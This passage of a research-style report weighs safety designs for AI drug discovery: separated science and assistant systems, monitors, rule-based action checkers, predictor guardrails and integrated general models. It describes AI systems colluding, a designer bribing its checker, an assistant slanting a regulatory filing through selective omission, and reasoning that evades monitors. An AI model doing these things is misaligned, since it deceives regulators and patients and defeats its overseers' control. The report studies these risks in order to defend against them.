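Extra systems must also be able to stop a plot. One commenter told Drexler that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both can be true, since a coup needs only some of the circle, while a secret needs everyone to keep it. The developers of the antibiotic would do better to add critics than more scientific systems that propose molecules. If they add two proposers, a plot still needs only one of the three proposers, plus the assistant. If they add two critics, either of which can raise an objection with the reviewers, a plot needs both critics as well.

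davidad describes another way to use an untrusted AI, which is to let it speed up a calculation without letting it affect whether the answer is correct. Some search algorithms rely on clever guesses about where to look first, but a bad guess only costs time. An AI that supplies the guesses has little opportunity to send messages or gain influence. In the antibiotic pipeline, this might work for finding a dose that satisfies a set of equations. It can't show that a molecule is safe for the kidneys unless somebody has a model of the kidney that is good enough to rely on.

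### Selection by adoption

The pipeline can come to favour molecules that people are easily persuaded to accept, even if the two systems don't conspire. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* describes outer-loop selection that comes from audits, but adoption can have the same effect. A company that pays for both systems will want to continue the research that leads to drugs on the market, and the assistant influences which drugs reach the market.

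Suppose the company runs several versions of the scientific system. Most of them propose molecules whose side effects appear within weeks, if there are any. One version, which has 10% of the computing time, tends to propose molecules that damage the kidneys slowly. In a one-year trial, its molecules look cleaner than the others, so the assistant can write a stronger filing for them. It gets 60% of them adopted, compared with 40% for the rest. If the company then divides the computing time in proportion to adopted molecules, the odds in this version's favour grow by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5, in each round:

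odds after n rounds = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

The version has 56% of the computing time after six rounds and 86% after ten. Its share grows because the company keeps whatever the assistant can get adopted. The version still has no information about regulators, and the assistant may have been honest throughout.

Drug development supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that outer-loop pressure is comparatively weak, since ten rounds of trials would take decades. Those rounds would also convey little information. Choosing one version out of twenty conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so ten choices convey at most about 43 bits. That is enough to select a tendency some version already has, but far too little to teach a version how a hospital pharmacist thinks.

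The pressure gets much stronger if the company speeds up the loop. It could ask the assistant to predict which molecules will be adopted and use the predictions to rank versions of the scientific system overnight, allowing hundreds of rounds a year. Training the scientific system on those predictions would bring back the pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid, with the assistant's model of humans as the source.

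The assistant's predictions should therefore never reach the scientific system or the people who train it. Approvals, sales figures and the assistant's success rate shouldn't influence decisions about which versions to continue. Laboratory results, trial measurements and other evidence about patients' bodies can go back to the scientific system. Kidney function several years after treatment matters most, because it would eventually count against a version that causes slow damage. A regulator's refusal can go back if people can restate the reason for it as a claim about the molecule that a laboratory can test.

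The company should also run long animal studies on a random sample of the molecules nobody adopted. Otherwise all its long-term evidence would come from molecules the assistant had succeeded with, and the assistant would still shape what the company learns.

These rules are hard to keep because a developer whose molecules never sell will eventually run out of money. A funder could solve this by paying the scientific system's developer a fixed fee for each molecule that meets the specification in independent tests, whether or not it is ever sold. But the developer would then be selecting for molecules that pass the tests, which favours molecules with flaws that the tests miss.

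### Harm that needs no collusion

Separating the systems can reduce the skilled persuasion behind a dangerous design, but it doesn't make the design safer. A molecule that destroys kidneys will do so whether an AI assistant or a human sales team brought it to market.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise the danger even with all the information in front of them. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the plans for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of nature they don't know. The best reply is that they could build one and feel the air. Similarly, the independent laboratory in the antibiotic pipeline can measure what a molecule does without understanding why. But it finds only the effects it measures, and only if they appear during the tests. Early trials on a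 few patients limit the damage from a bad drug, but a small trial may not be possible for a design that multiplies by itself or takes effect on a huge scale.

In Hubinger's version of this worry, the scientific system works as intended but might produce technology that makes powerful AI much easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be safe. A new material for computer chips could do this, and reviewers who checked it only for defects would find nothing wrong.

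His other worry, that a confined system could create unconfined models, might come true by accident. For example, chemists might ask for a faster way to screen molecules, and the scientific system might write a program that learns from whatever data it receives. If somebody later runs that program on patient records and doctors' notes, it will learn about people, even though the system that wrote it never did. The antibiotic pipeline's fixed format prevents this because it accepts structures, numbers and synthesis steps but no software. A scientific system whose job is to write software can't have that protection.

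The format doesn't help if the new model arises inside the scientific system during training. Hubinger sees two options. Developers can try to prevent the system from running any internal search for ways to achieve a goal, or they can allow only myopic searches, in which the system evaluates each output by a fixed standard and ignores its later consequences. He hopes that both are easier to enforce in a system without human models, because modelling an agent such as a person may make a system more like an agent itself. He is unsure which option is right. He also says that passing safety guarantees on to models created by other models is a problem for all the proposals he reviews, but especially for this design.

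People can also misuse the two systems by combining them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that someone can carry out a harmful task by combining AI models that are each safe alone. The handoff between the systems does not stop an outsider who has access to both and carries the results across personally. Developers can limit who may use the scientific system, but each developer would see only half of a suspicious pattern. To detect the whole pattern, someone independent of both developers would have to be able to compare the two sets of requests.

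### One narrow system with an alarm

Yudkowsky told Drexler that he would rather build a single system that thinks only about its technical task. For example, it would think about nanotechnology and one application of it, but not about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. Its developers would try to make it accept correction, and would monitor its internal workings with an alarm that goes off if the system starts to reason about human or artificial minds. Yudkowsky still thought the plan would probably fail, but considered it much safer than a group of AIs set to watch each other.

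He objects to such a group because its members have to think about deception to detect it. They start out with knowledge of other minds, AI systems and how adversaries behave, which is the knowledge a dangerous system would need. In his single system, any sign of such thinking would be evidence that the developers' basic assumptions had failed.

The developers would therefore have to abandon that line of research when the alarm went off. Yudkowsky warned against deleting the suspicious train of thought and carrying on, because the alarm would eventually miss one. If the alarm has a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches twenty in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Deleting the ones it catches also leaves the system with the ones it misses, which makes the safety measure itself another case of outer-loop selection.

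Adding AI critics, the remedy for having only two systems, makes collusion harder, but on Yudkowsky's view it also adds systems to the pipeline that are good at thinking about deception. Developers could avoid part of this problem by giving the critics narrow jobs. A critic that recalculates a molecule's toxicity can find an error without considering whether it was deliberate, but it would probably miss a deception spread over several calculations that each look correct.

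Other participants doubted that the single system could do enough. One asked how Yudkowsky knew that anybody could design the technology he wanted without thinking about minds. Another argued that even a superintelligence couldn't skip the many experiments that nanotechnology would require. An antibiotic is an easier case than most, because it acts on bacteria and its designer needs to know about bodies rather than minds. A painkiller would be harder. The only way to find out whether it works is to ask patients how they feel, and a system that took their answers seriously might set off the alarm for a good reason.

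The alarm also has to work, and Yudkowsky assumed only an imperfect one. His plan has no assistant, so after the system delivered a molecule, people would have to run the trials, write the filing and persuade the hospitals.

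## The case for adding monitoring of the assistant

Most companies would rather give the trials, the filing and the persuasion to an assistant. In the basic two-system design, the assistant could spend two years unsupervised, writing to trial doctors, answering the regulator and negotiating with hospitals. Advocates of monitoring object because the assistant has both a model of humans and the means to act on it.

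Separation keeps most chemistry knowledge out of the assistant, but the assistant needs little of it to write a persuasive letter. Monitoring makes it harder for the assistant to misuse its knowledge without anyone noticing, though it doesn't change what the assistant knows.

### Records, reviewers and the power to stop

For the antibiotic, the record should include every document the assistant opens, every draft and message it produces, and the information it had at the time. A reviewer who finds a warning missing needs that information to tell whether the assistant left the warning out or never saw it. The record can also include the assistant's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

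People can't read all of this. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who said that AI agents produce too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI. So an AI would read the whole record and pass a small part of it to people. Ideally a different developer would supply that AI, since one built from the assistant's own model might share its blind spots. The people who read what it passes on should have nothing to gain from the drug's approval, which rules out the company's sales staff.

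Reviewers need to be able to hold a single action, pause a whole session or take the assistant out of service. They can check drafts afterwards, but a letter to a patient can't be recalled once it is sent. They therefore need to check submissions, payments and messages to patients or regulators beforehand, even though each check causes a delay.

### What a narrow job makes easier

An assistant that only prepares trial filings has a short list of expected actions. It reads the approved summary and the trial data, drafts a section, sends the draft to a named person, asks the handoff team questions and uploads the finished filing. If it tries to open an account with a hospital's purchasing department, a reviewer can flag the action without working out the reason for it, because it isn't on the list. A general assistant that handles a company's correspondence, purchases and travel has no such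 list, so a monitor has to judge each action by its apparent purpose.

Suppose the assistant takes 10,000 actions in a year, ten of them seriously wrong, and the monitor catches nine of the ten. If it flags 1% of the harmless actions, reviewers get about 109 flags, and only one in twelve is a serious error. If the short list cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, they get about 19 flags, and nearly half are serious errors.

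The list doesn't help with an account that is true but selective. For the molecule that damages kidneys after two years, the assistant might write that no patient in the one-year trial developed kidney failure, but leave out that creatinine rose slightly in a third of them. It would have read permitted data, drafted a permitted section and sent it to the right person, and every sentence would pass a fact-check.

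Two checks offer a partial remedy. The handoff team's approved summary lists the known risks and open questions, so a simple program can check that each one appears in the filing. Reviewers can also compare the data the assistant opened with the data it cited, which would reveal the missing creatinine figures. But the assistant could include the figures on page 400, in a table that few people will read. Whether that misleads anyone depends on how regulators read filings, which the assistant may understand better than the reviewers do.

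### Fixed rules outside the model

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory propose that, in scientific workflows, fixed rules outside the model should decide which actions go through. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no unforgeable mark of where each part came from, so a sentence in a document can end up working as an instruction. Training makes this less likely but can't rule it out, so they treat the model as untrusted and put the decisions in a small program that contains no language model. Their design, the Trinity Defense Architecture, has three parts.

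Action governance starts with a finite list of action types, which the organisation using the assistant writes. The model proposes an action from the list in a fixed format. A rule-based checker then applies a function

σ(action, parameters, context) → {allow, deny}

where the context includes who is asking and how sensitive the data are. If the answer is "allow", another piece of software carries out the action. Persuasive wording can't change the result, because the rules take no account of arguments.

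Information-flow control attaches a label, such as untrusted, internal or confidential, to every document, tool result and stored memory. Information can't move to a less trusted place unless someone declassifies it in a recorded step. In the antibiotic pipeline, similar labels could help enforce the handoff. The company could mark the assistant's notes on trial doctors so that they can't reach the scientific system, and let only the handoff team lift the restriction.

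Privilege separation splits the assistant itself into a planner and a worker. The planner reads outside material and proposes actions but can't carry out sensitive ones. The worker carries out approved actions but sees outside material only as labelled summaries or extracted fields. The worker, which can submit a filing, therefore never reads a stranger's letter directly.

Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the checker follows its rules deterministically, contains no language model and handles every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that is off the list or that the rules deny. This follows almost directly from the set-up, but it is useful in practice because people only have to verify a short program and a set of rules, which is much easier than predicting how a language model will behave.

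The guarantee covers whether an action is authorised, but authorised actions can still do harm. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a user who is allowed to send emails and sends harmful ones. Similarly, an assistant that is allowed to submit filings can submit a slanted one. Bhattarai and Vu also describe "provenance laundering", in which a speculation in a source document becomes a fact in a summary, then an assumption in an analysis and finally a premise in a recommendation. Labels help reviewers trace the claim to its source, but somebody still has to notice how much of the original uncertainty was dropped.

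Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously the objection that good rules may be too hard to write, since no general method can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They reply that the checker only has to enforce rules that people specify, and they accept that cautious rules will sometimes block legitimate work. Such blocking seems a bigger problem for a general assistant than for one that only prepares filings. Bhattarai and Vu report no test results, but their targets include no executed violations in tests with malicious documents, wrongful blocks below 5% and a median decision time under 50 milliseconds.

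### A predictor as a guardrail

To catch a harmful action that the rules permit, a monitor has to estimate the action's consequences. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system for this called Scientist AI, which explains and predicts events but pursues no goals. The design restricts the system's goals and ability to act but lets it learn about everything, including people, so despite its name it is not a scientific system in this report's sense.

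As a guardrail, the scientific AI would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. For instance, a rule against misleading the regulator might forbid only false statements, or it might also forbid leaving out anything important. A filing that is accurate but leaves out something important violates the second interpretation, so a guardrail with accurate estimates would block it even though it complies with the first.

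A guardrail with goals of its own could make a deal with the assistant, as in Yudkowsky's example of the designer that bribes its checker. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes two training features meant to prevent such goals. LawZero is a nonprofit launched in June 2025 by Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first feature, contextualisation, separates facts from claims in the training data. "The drug is safe" becomes "the company's press release claimed that the drug is safe", and the Predictor, the system's central component, has to estimate whether the claim is true. The Predictor therefore learns to explain what people say without imitating them.

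The second feature, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards the Predictor for what its predictions cause. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game. A system rewarded when its predictions later came true could similarly learn to make them come true, so LawZero would reward the Predictor only for how well its probabilities match a fixed dataset.

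Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal definition of the guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H. The Predictor estimates its probability if an answer goes out and if the system withholds it, and the guardrail calculates

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

The guardrail treats a negative Δ as zero and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. The definition covers the Predictor's own answers, but the same comparison could apply to the assistant's actions. Suppose H is serious kidney damage in a group of patients, with a probability of 2% if the assistant submits the filing and 0.5% if it doesn't. Then Δ is about 1.4, so submitting the filing roughly quadruples the odds of harm. With α set at 1, the guardrail would block the filing.

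This baseline is a problem for medicine because almost any useful drug carries more risk of side effects than no drug, while patients with resistant infections may die without one. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option and say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. The company could instead compare the proposed filing with a complete one, so that Δ would measure the harm from omissions.

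The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the training target equally well, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper doesn't measure R or C but argues that both are small, because causing the harm would take many coordinated underestimates and training doesn't reward coordinating them.

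That reasoning doesn't fit a slanted filing very well, because the bound covers harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, and one wrong estimate could be enough to let the filing through. The bound also excludes errors due to missing data. If nobody has followed patients for two years, the Predictor may be no better than the reviewers at estimating what happens to their kidneys.

The guardrail also combines knowledge that the two-system design keeps separate. To forecast how a filing will affect patients, the Predictor needs to model both the drug and the regulator. Its safety then depends on its having no goals, but Kumar and Garrabrant wanted systems without human models partly because nobody can be sure about a system's goals. Anyone who accepts their argument should be cautious about making an exception for the guardrail.

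The two designs can work together. *AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI inside a wider architecture with independent verification and operational controls, and calls the two complementary. In the antibiotic pipeline, fixed rules could reject anything not on the list, the Predictor could assess what remains, and people could decide the doubtful cases.

### What LawZero has built so far

The full Scientist AI guardrail is still a research project. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a formal safety case that rests on assumptions, which the team has proposed experiments to test. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, partly for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero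 receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero lists papers on its research page and says there that it expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails. In November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described researchers as building the system.

The first version may be simpler than the full design. LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes fine-tuning existing language models as guardrails in the short term. Those models learned by imitating people, so they may have picked up the human-like drives that the full design is supposed to avoid.

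### Monitoring in use at OpenAI

OpenAI already monitors its general agents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. The company paused internal access after the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests hadn't captured. It restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's training and adding a monitor that reviews whole sessions. A series of steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved, even if each step looks acceptable. For example, fifty small edits that each shorten a caveat could produce a selective filing.

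OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false. That is reasonable when the user is a programmer checking a coding task. But in the antibiotic pipeline, the user is the company that wants the drug approved, so the alert should also go to someone else.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. These results are encouraging, but the post gives no counts, the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and OpenAI was assessing its own system.

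In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which uses significant computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says there is "no substitute" for alignment, which implies that monitoring the assistant can't make up for having trained it badly.

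The overview also says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment. It may be, but there could also be fewer flags because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI says its monitorability findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection.

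Accounts differ on why OpenAI's Astra model writes down less of its reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a process that leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected that the original report had caused undue alarm. According to Axios, OpenAI denies that Astra's reasoning has become hidden and says that the model only writes it down less often, which the company didn't intend. According to TNW (2026), Pachocki was also one of about forty researchers who in July 2025 called the ability to monitor written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

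In the antibiotic example, this is a reason not to rely on the assistant's written reasoning. Fixed rules and checks of the filing against the trial data still work if the reasoning becomes unreadable. The company also may not need the newest model to prepare filings, so it could keep using one whose reasoning is easier to follow.

OpenAI uses its monitoring results to improve its models, and reports that training against failures from real use made the long-running model safer in practice. But correcting only the failures that the monitor detects is another case of outer-loop selection. The antibiotic company could guard against this by having independent experts audit a random sample of filings in depth, and never using those audits to train the assistant or adjust the monitor.

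## The case for one integrated system

Fixed rules, session monitors and random audits would also work on a single general system that does both scientific and human-facing work, and advocates of integration would use them there. They think a system without knowledge of people loses too much usefulness, and some also think people can oversee a system better if it understands what they want.

### Information about what people want

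Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made the argument about usefulness in reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain, so b bits reduce N possible behaviours to

N / 2ᵇ

Shah expects the most useful systems to be those that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. A system with a good idea of what people want already understands people well, whether or not anyone deliberately built in a human model. Developers who want to avoid human models therefore have to give the system less of this information, which makes it less useful.

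Suppose the scientific system could propose a million molecules, and the specification sets four independent requirements, each of which one molecule in ten meets. The specification supplies 4 × log₂ 10, or about 13.3 bits of information, and leaves about 100 molecules. Choosing one of those takes another 6.6 bits, mostly about people. For example, patients might accept nausea if the treatment were shorter, and many might already take a heart drug that reacts badly with some of the candidates. An integrated system could use what it knows about patients to choose. In the two-system design, the reviewers supply the missing information when they pick from the list. That is easy enough for one decision about 100 molecules, but much harder for a task with thousands of small choices, such as designing the software that runs a hospital.

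Shah thinks that many safety proposals seem to work without human models only because their supporters argue that they are safe and don't ask whether they are useful. A rule to prefer low-impact actions, for instance, gives the system little information. He worries that a version strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would stop the system from doing anything. He thinks narrow tools with formal specifications may be an exception, although he expects a limit on how useful they can become. The scientific system in the antibiotic pipeline is roughly such a tool.

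In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that specifications are hard to write and that modelling people may be the best way to perform well on some tasks. Developers may want to reproduce a part of human thinking, and that part may carry information about human preferences that they can't easily remove. Even the transit system in Kumar and Garrabrant's example is hard to describe without describing its passengers, who determine how many seats it needs and when rush hour falls.

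### Overseeing a system that knows people

Shah and Garrabrant spent much of their 2021 discussion of the question on oversight. Developers can reward a system for its results alone or also give it feedback on how it reached them. Results in chemistry contain little information about people, but comments on the system's reasoning contain more, including what reviewers notice and approve of. Shah accepted that such comments might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up the number. He guessed an increase of 1% for a sales system, because its task already involves so much information about people.

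Withholding those comments is also risky, because a system rewarded only for results may reach them in ways nobody would accept. It might, for example, learn to ignore toxicity data that rarely affects its score. A chemist who could read and correct its reasoning might catch this, but the corrections would also teach the system what chemists check. Keeping the scientific system ignorant of people therefore means giving up some oversight of its reasoning.

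Garrabrant had come to think that oversight was the best reason for keeping a scientific AI from thinking about people. He thought developers might, with enough work, learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that legitimately thinks about people is also planning to manipulate them. Thinking about people is part of an integrated system's job, so detecting such thoughts would not warn developers of manipulation. Shah agreed that integration makes oversight harder but was much more optimistic that developers could manage it.

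Shah thought a science-only system would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than people, because it couldn't easily deceive them. He was much more afraid of a far more capable one. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and people, and it might learn very quickly. Its developers would then have a system that understood people but had never been trained to do what they want. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on science-only systems forever either.

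Neither of them was discussing a pair of systems, and having an assistant in the pair strengthens the case for integration. Developers have to make the assistant trustworthy whether or not it is kept separate. If they succeed, they could probably use the same methods on a system that also does chemistry, and if they fail badly, the assistant is dangerous even without the chemistry. Separation is most valuable between these extremes, where an assistant that slants one filing in fifty, for example, does less harm if it can't also choose the molecule.

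Hubinger also objects that a science-only AI can't help make later AI systems safe. Of the 11 proposals he reviews, it is the only one with this limitation. Its safety depends on its not thinking about people at all, so it can't work on aligning other AIs with them. He suggests using it to develop technologies that might help indirectly, such as simulating a whole human brain on a computer, but doubts this would work. In the two-system design, the assistant could do some alignment research. But the research takes technical skill as well as an understanding of people, so a developer who built an assistant good at it would have built something close to an integrated system.

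Hubinger also thinks that purely technical work, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other use of advanced AI. Developers who mainly want new medicines might therefore find a science-only system good enough.

### Research systems built on general models

Several developers have already chosen general models for scientific work. Jonah Cool of Anthropic praised AlphaFold, the specialist model that predicts protein structures, but said his company wants AI to work with research teams throughout the scientific process, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). On Biomni, a Stanford platform, for example, a researcher makes a request in plain English, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model chooses among hundreds of tools and datasets. Anthropic says the agent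 can also form hypotheses and design experimental protocols.

Google's Co-Scientist has had more laboratory testing than most such systems. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents that all run on Gemini, Google's general language model. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints or ideas. A supervisor agent divides the work. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists, and a reflection agent reviews them using web search. A ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, an evolution agent rewrites the stronger ones, and a meta-review agent draws lessons from the results for the next round. The agents can call specialised AI models, and the scientist can step in at any point.

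The team asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that could be repurposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions for testing, and three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, and experts picked three. One of these, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The concentration that produced half its full effect was 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and 180 nanomolar in a line of non-leukaemia cells, a promising gap. But in two of the other three leukaemia lines, that concentration was 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was more toxic to the non-leukaemia cells than to those cancer cells.

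Co-Scientist also proposed three targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown liver tissues. In a third test, Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question that a research group had already answered but not published. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding. But the group had chosen the question, and knowing which question has an interesting answer is a substantial part of research.

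The best example of integration's benefits came after the leukaemia experiments. The team gave Co-Scientist information about patients, including age, genetic risk and other medicines, and asked which patients binimetinib, one of the successful drugs, might suit. It suggested frail patients who had already had many treatments. Many leukaemia patients take antifungal drugs that interfere with how the body breaks down other medicines, and binimetinib largely avoids this problem because the body breaks it down by a different route. With a strict handoff, one system would have had the chemistry and the other the patient information, and the link might have gone unnoticed.

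People still needed to check the suggestion. An earlier trial had found that binimetinib alone did little for heavily treated patients with certain mutations, a group that overlaps with the one Co-Scientist picked. Gottweis and colleagues say that good laboratory results don't guarantee success in patients.

Robin, a system built by the research nonprofit FutureHouse, covers more of the experimental cycle. It uses some agents to search the literature and others to analyse data. It proposes hypotheses and experiments, interprets the results after people run the experiments, and revises its hypotheses. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes both systems and argues that readers should ask how strong a claim each test supports. The leukaemia results support the claim that Co-Scientist can help experts find drugs worth testing, which is much weaker than the claim that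 it can find treatments.

### General and specialist models on the same tasks

The comparisons so far don't settle whether general models do better science than specialist ones. Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to rank Co-Scientist's answers to 11 research problems against those of three other AI models. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 was best and 4 was worst. But four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so its lead was small. The other three were also general language models, so the test didn't compare Co-Scientist with a specialist.

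Protein design comes closer to a direct comparison. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two general models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, a common way for drugs to work. Over 20% of their designs across 15 targets attached. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%, and that two outside firms made and tested the proteins. On one target, Mythos Preview reached 40%, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Success rates ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target.

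These figures compare a general model that uses specialist tools with people who probably used similar tools. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two testing firms, divides this kind of work into three layers: a general model that interprets the goal and plans the campaign, specialist models that predict structures and design proteins, and an automated laboratory that measures the results. The general model took over the planning, which protein engineers would otherwise have done. The result is not evidence that it could replace the specialist models.

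Specialist models can also do well at what they were built for. Basecamp Research says 97% of the antibiotic peptides (short proteins) designed by its EDEN model were active in the laboratory against bacteria that the World Health Organization considers a priority. One worked about as well as a last-line antibiotic in infected mice. These results come from a company announcement, AAP's *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science*, and don't measure safety in people. Researchers can now use EDEN within Claude Science, which *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a research application that combines their usual tools and keeps outputs that people can audit.

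A fairer test of the information argument would be to train two models with equal computing power, one on science alone and one on everything, and give both the same tools and problems. None of these results comes from such a test.

### The enzyme search

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with only "high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the discovery as an early result of using general models for biology.

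Scientists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes over 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20 and wrote a report on each, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to an enzyme gene, counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions of the pattern. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

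Narrowing 200,000 enzymes to 20 is a ten-thousandfold reduction, which takes about 13.3 bits of information, the same amount that the four written requirements supplied in the antibiotic example. Here much of that information came from Claude's own sense of what biologists find interesting, which it could have learned only from their writing. A science-only system would have needed a definition, such as an enzyme gene beside an unfamiliar pattern that recurs in many viruses, and writing that definition would have required a good idea of what to look for. This is probably the best recent illustration of Shah's argument.

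But people supplied the type of enzyme as well as the word "interesting", and that choice excluded almost all of biology. Human scientists also carried out all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so Claude's contribution was to recognise features of the system around it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and outside scientists describe the finding as early and incremental in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

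Some of the information may also have come from another laboratory. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had found the same genes in the same viruses but hadn't published the work. The group had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), Mestre says he had discussed unpublished results with Claude and connected it to his project files on Google Drive and his Slack messages. He also says experts had prepared the dataset in advance, so people had already defined the area Claude was working in. He can't say for certain whether his work influenced the result, and Anthropic denies that it did.

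If the information did pass from Mestre to the search, that was because one family of models both helped scientists with their daily work and looked for discoveries. A scientific system with its own memory and a separate developer would have had no access to his messages. People could also have checked a list of everything it had received, which would have made it much easier to tell who discovered what. The episode supports Shah's point about usefulness, but it also shows why a developer might want separate memory even if manipulation were not a concern.

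### Where a handoff could go

Defenders of separation can point out that these integrated systems already have boundaries between their parts. EDEN is a separate model that Claude calls when it needs a peptide, and the protein campaign passed designs from a planner to specialist tools and then to outside laboratories. Developers could put people at these handoffs without rebuilding the specialist models.

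Human review seems more practical just before laboratory testing than at each call to a scientific model. A general model may call a structure predictor thousands of times while it improves a design, and nobody could review every call. Somebody already has to order the physical tests, and that person could examine the whole batch first. But by then a general model has chosen the target, read the literature and selected the designs. Because that model knows about people, the record that reaches the reviewers no longer provides the independent evidence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

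A handoff between the planner and the specialist models would protect that independence better. People would write the request to EDEN, and EDEN's designs would go to the laboratory without passing through Claude. This is close to the two-system design, with EDEN as the scientific system. But it would lose most of what the general model contributed to the protein campaign, where its job was to plan and repeatedly adjust.

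Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* suggests that developers could recover some of this with more components. He argues that many task-focused services, including some that help develop new ones, could together cover the range of work people want from a general AI. For example, one component might suggest targets from genetic data and another might check designs for toxicity. Hubinger thinks the value of narrow systems depends on whether truly general ones are feasible and economically necessary. Current practice supports Drexler's view that specialist components are useful, but developers have mostly chosen a general model to coordinate them.

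### Whether scientific ability comes apart from general ability

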